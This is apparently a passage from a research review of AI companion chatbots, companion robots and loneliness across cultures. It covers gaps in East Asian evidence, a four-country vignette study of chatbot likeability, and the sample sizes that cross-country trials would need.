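The most important gap in the evidence is on chatbots in East Asia, because millions of people there already use them. Chinese users describe both comfort and lost friendships in interviews, but the interviews had no comparison group. ICT Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* mentions a South Korean study of regular conversations with a social chatbot, so the table's cell for East Asian chatbots is nearly empty rather than empty. No East Asian study matches the year-long survey in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict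 Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Studies of young adults with companion robots are missing in both regions. The table leaves out romance games because they have had no comparable trial.

The attitude surveys can't fill these cells, because people in two countries can differ in how much they like chatbots and still respond to them in the same way. For example, *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) showed 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria written conversations with a chatbot. In some, the chatbot behaved like a companion, for instance by telling the user that their feelings were normal. Overall ratings of chatbots differed between countries, but the companion behaviour made the chatbot less likeable, and this effect didn't vary by country. The participants only read the conversations, so the study can't show whether using a companion chatbot affects loneliness.

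To find out whether culture changes the effect, researchers would have to run the same trial in two countries, with the same device and people who were equally lonely at the start. Both trials would need to be larger than most so far. If a team repeated the 68-person Tokyo trial in Manchester with the same number of people and found no benefit, the robot's effect would be 3.1 points larger in Tokyo. But the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from roughly −0.8 to 7.0, so chance could explain it. The team would need about 220 people in each city for a good chance of detecting a difference that large.
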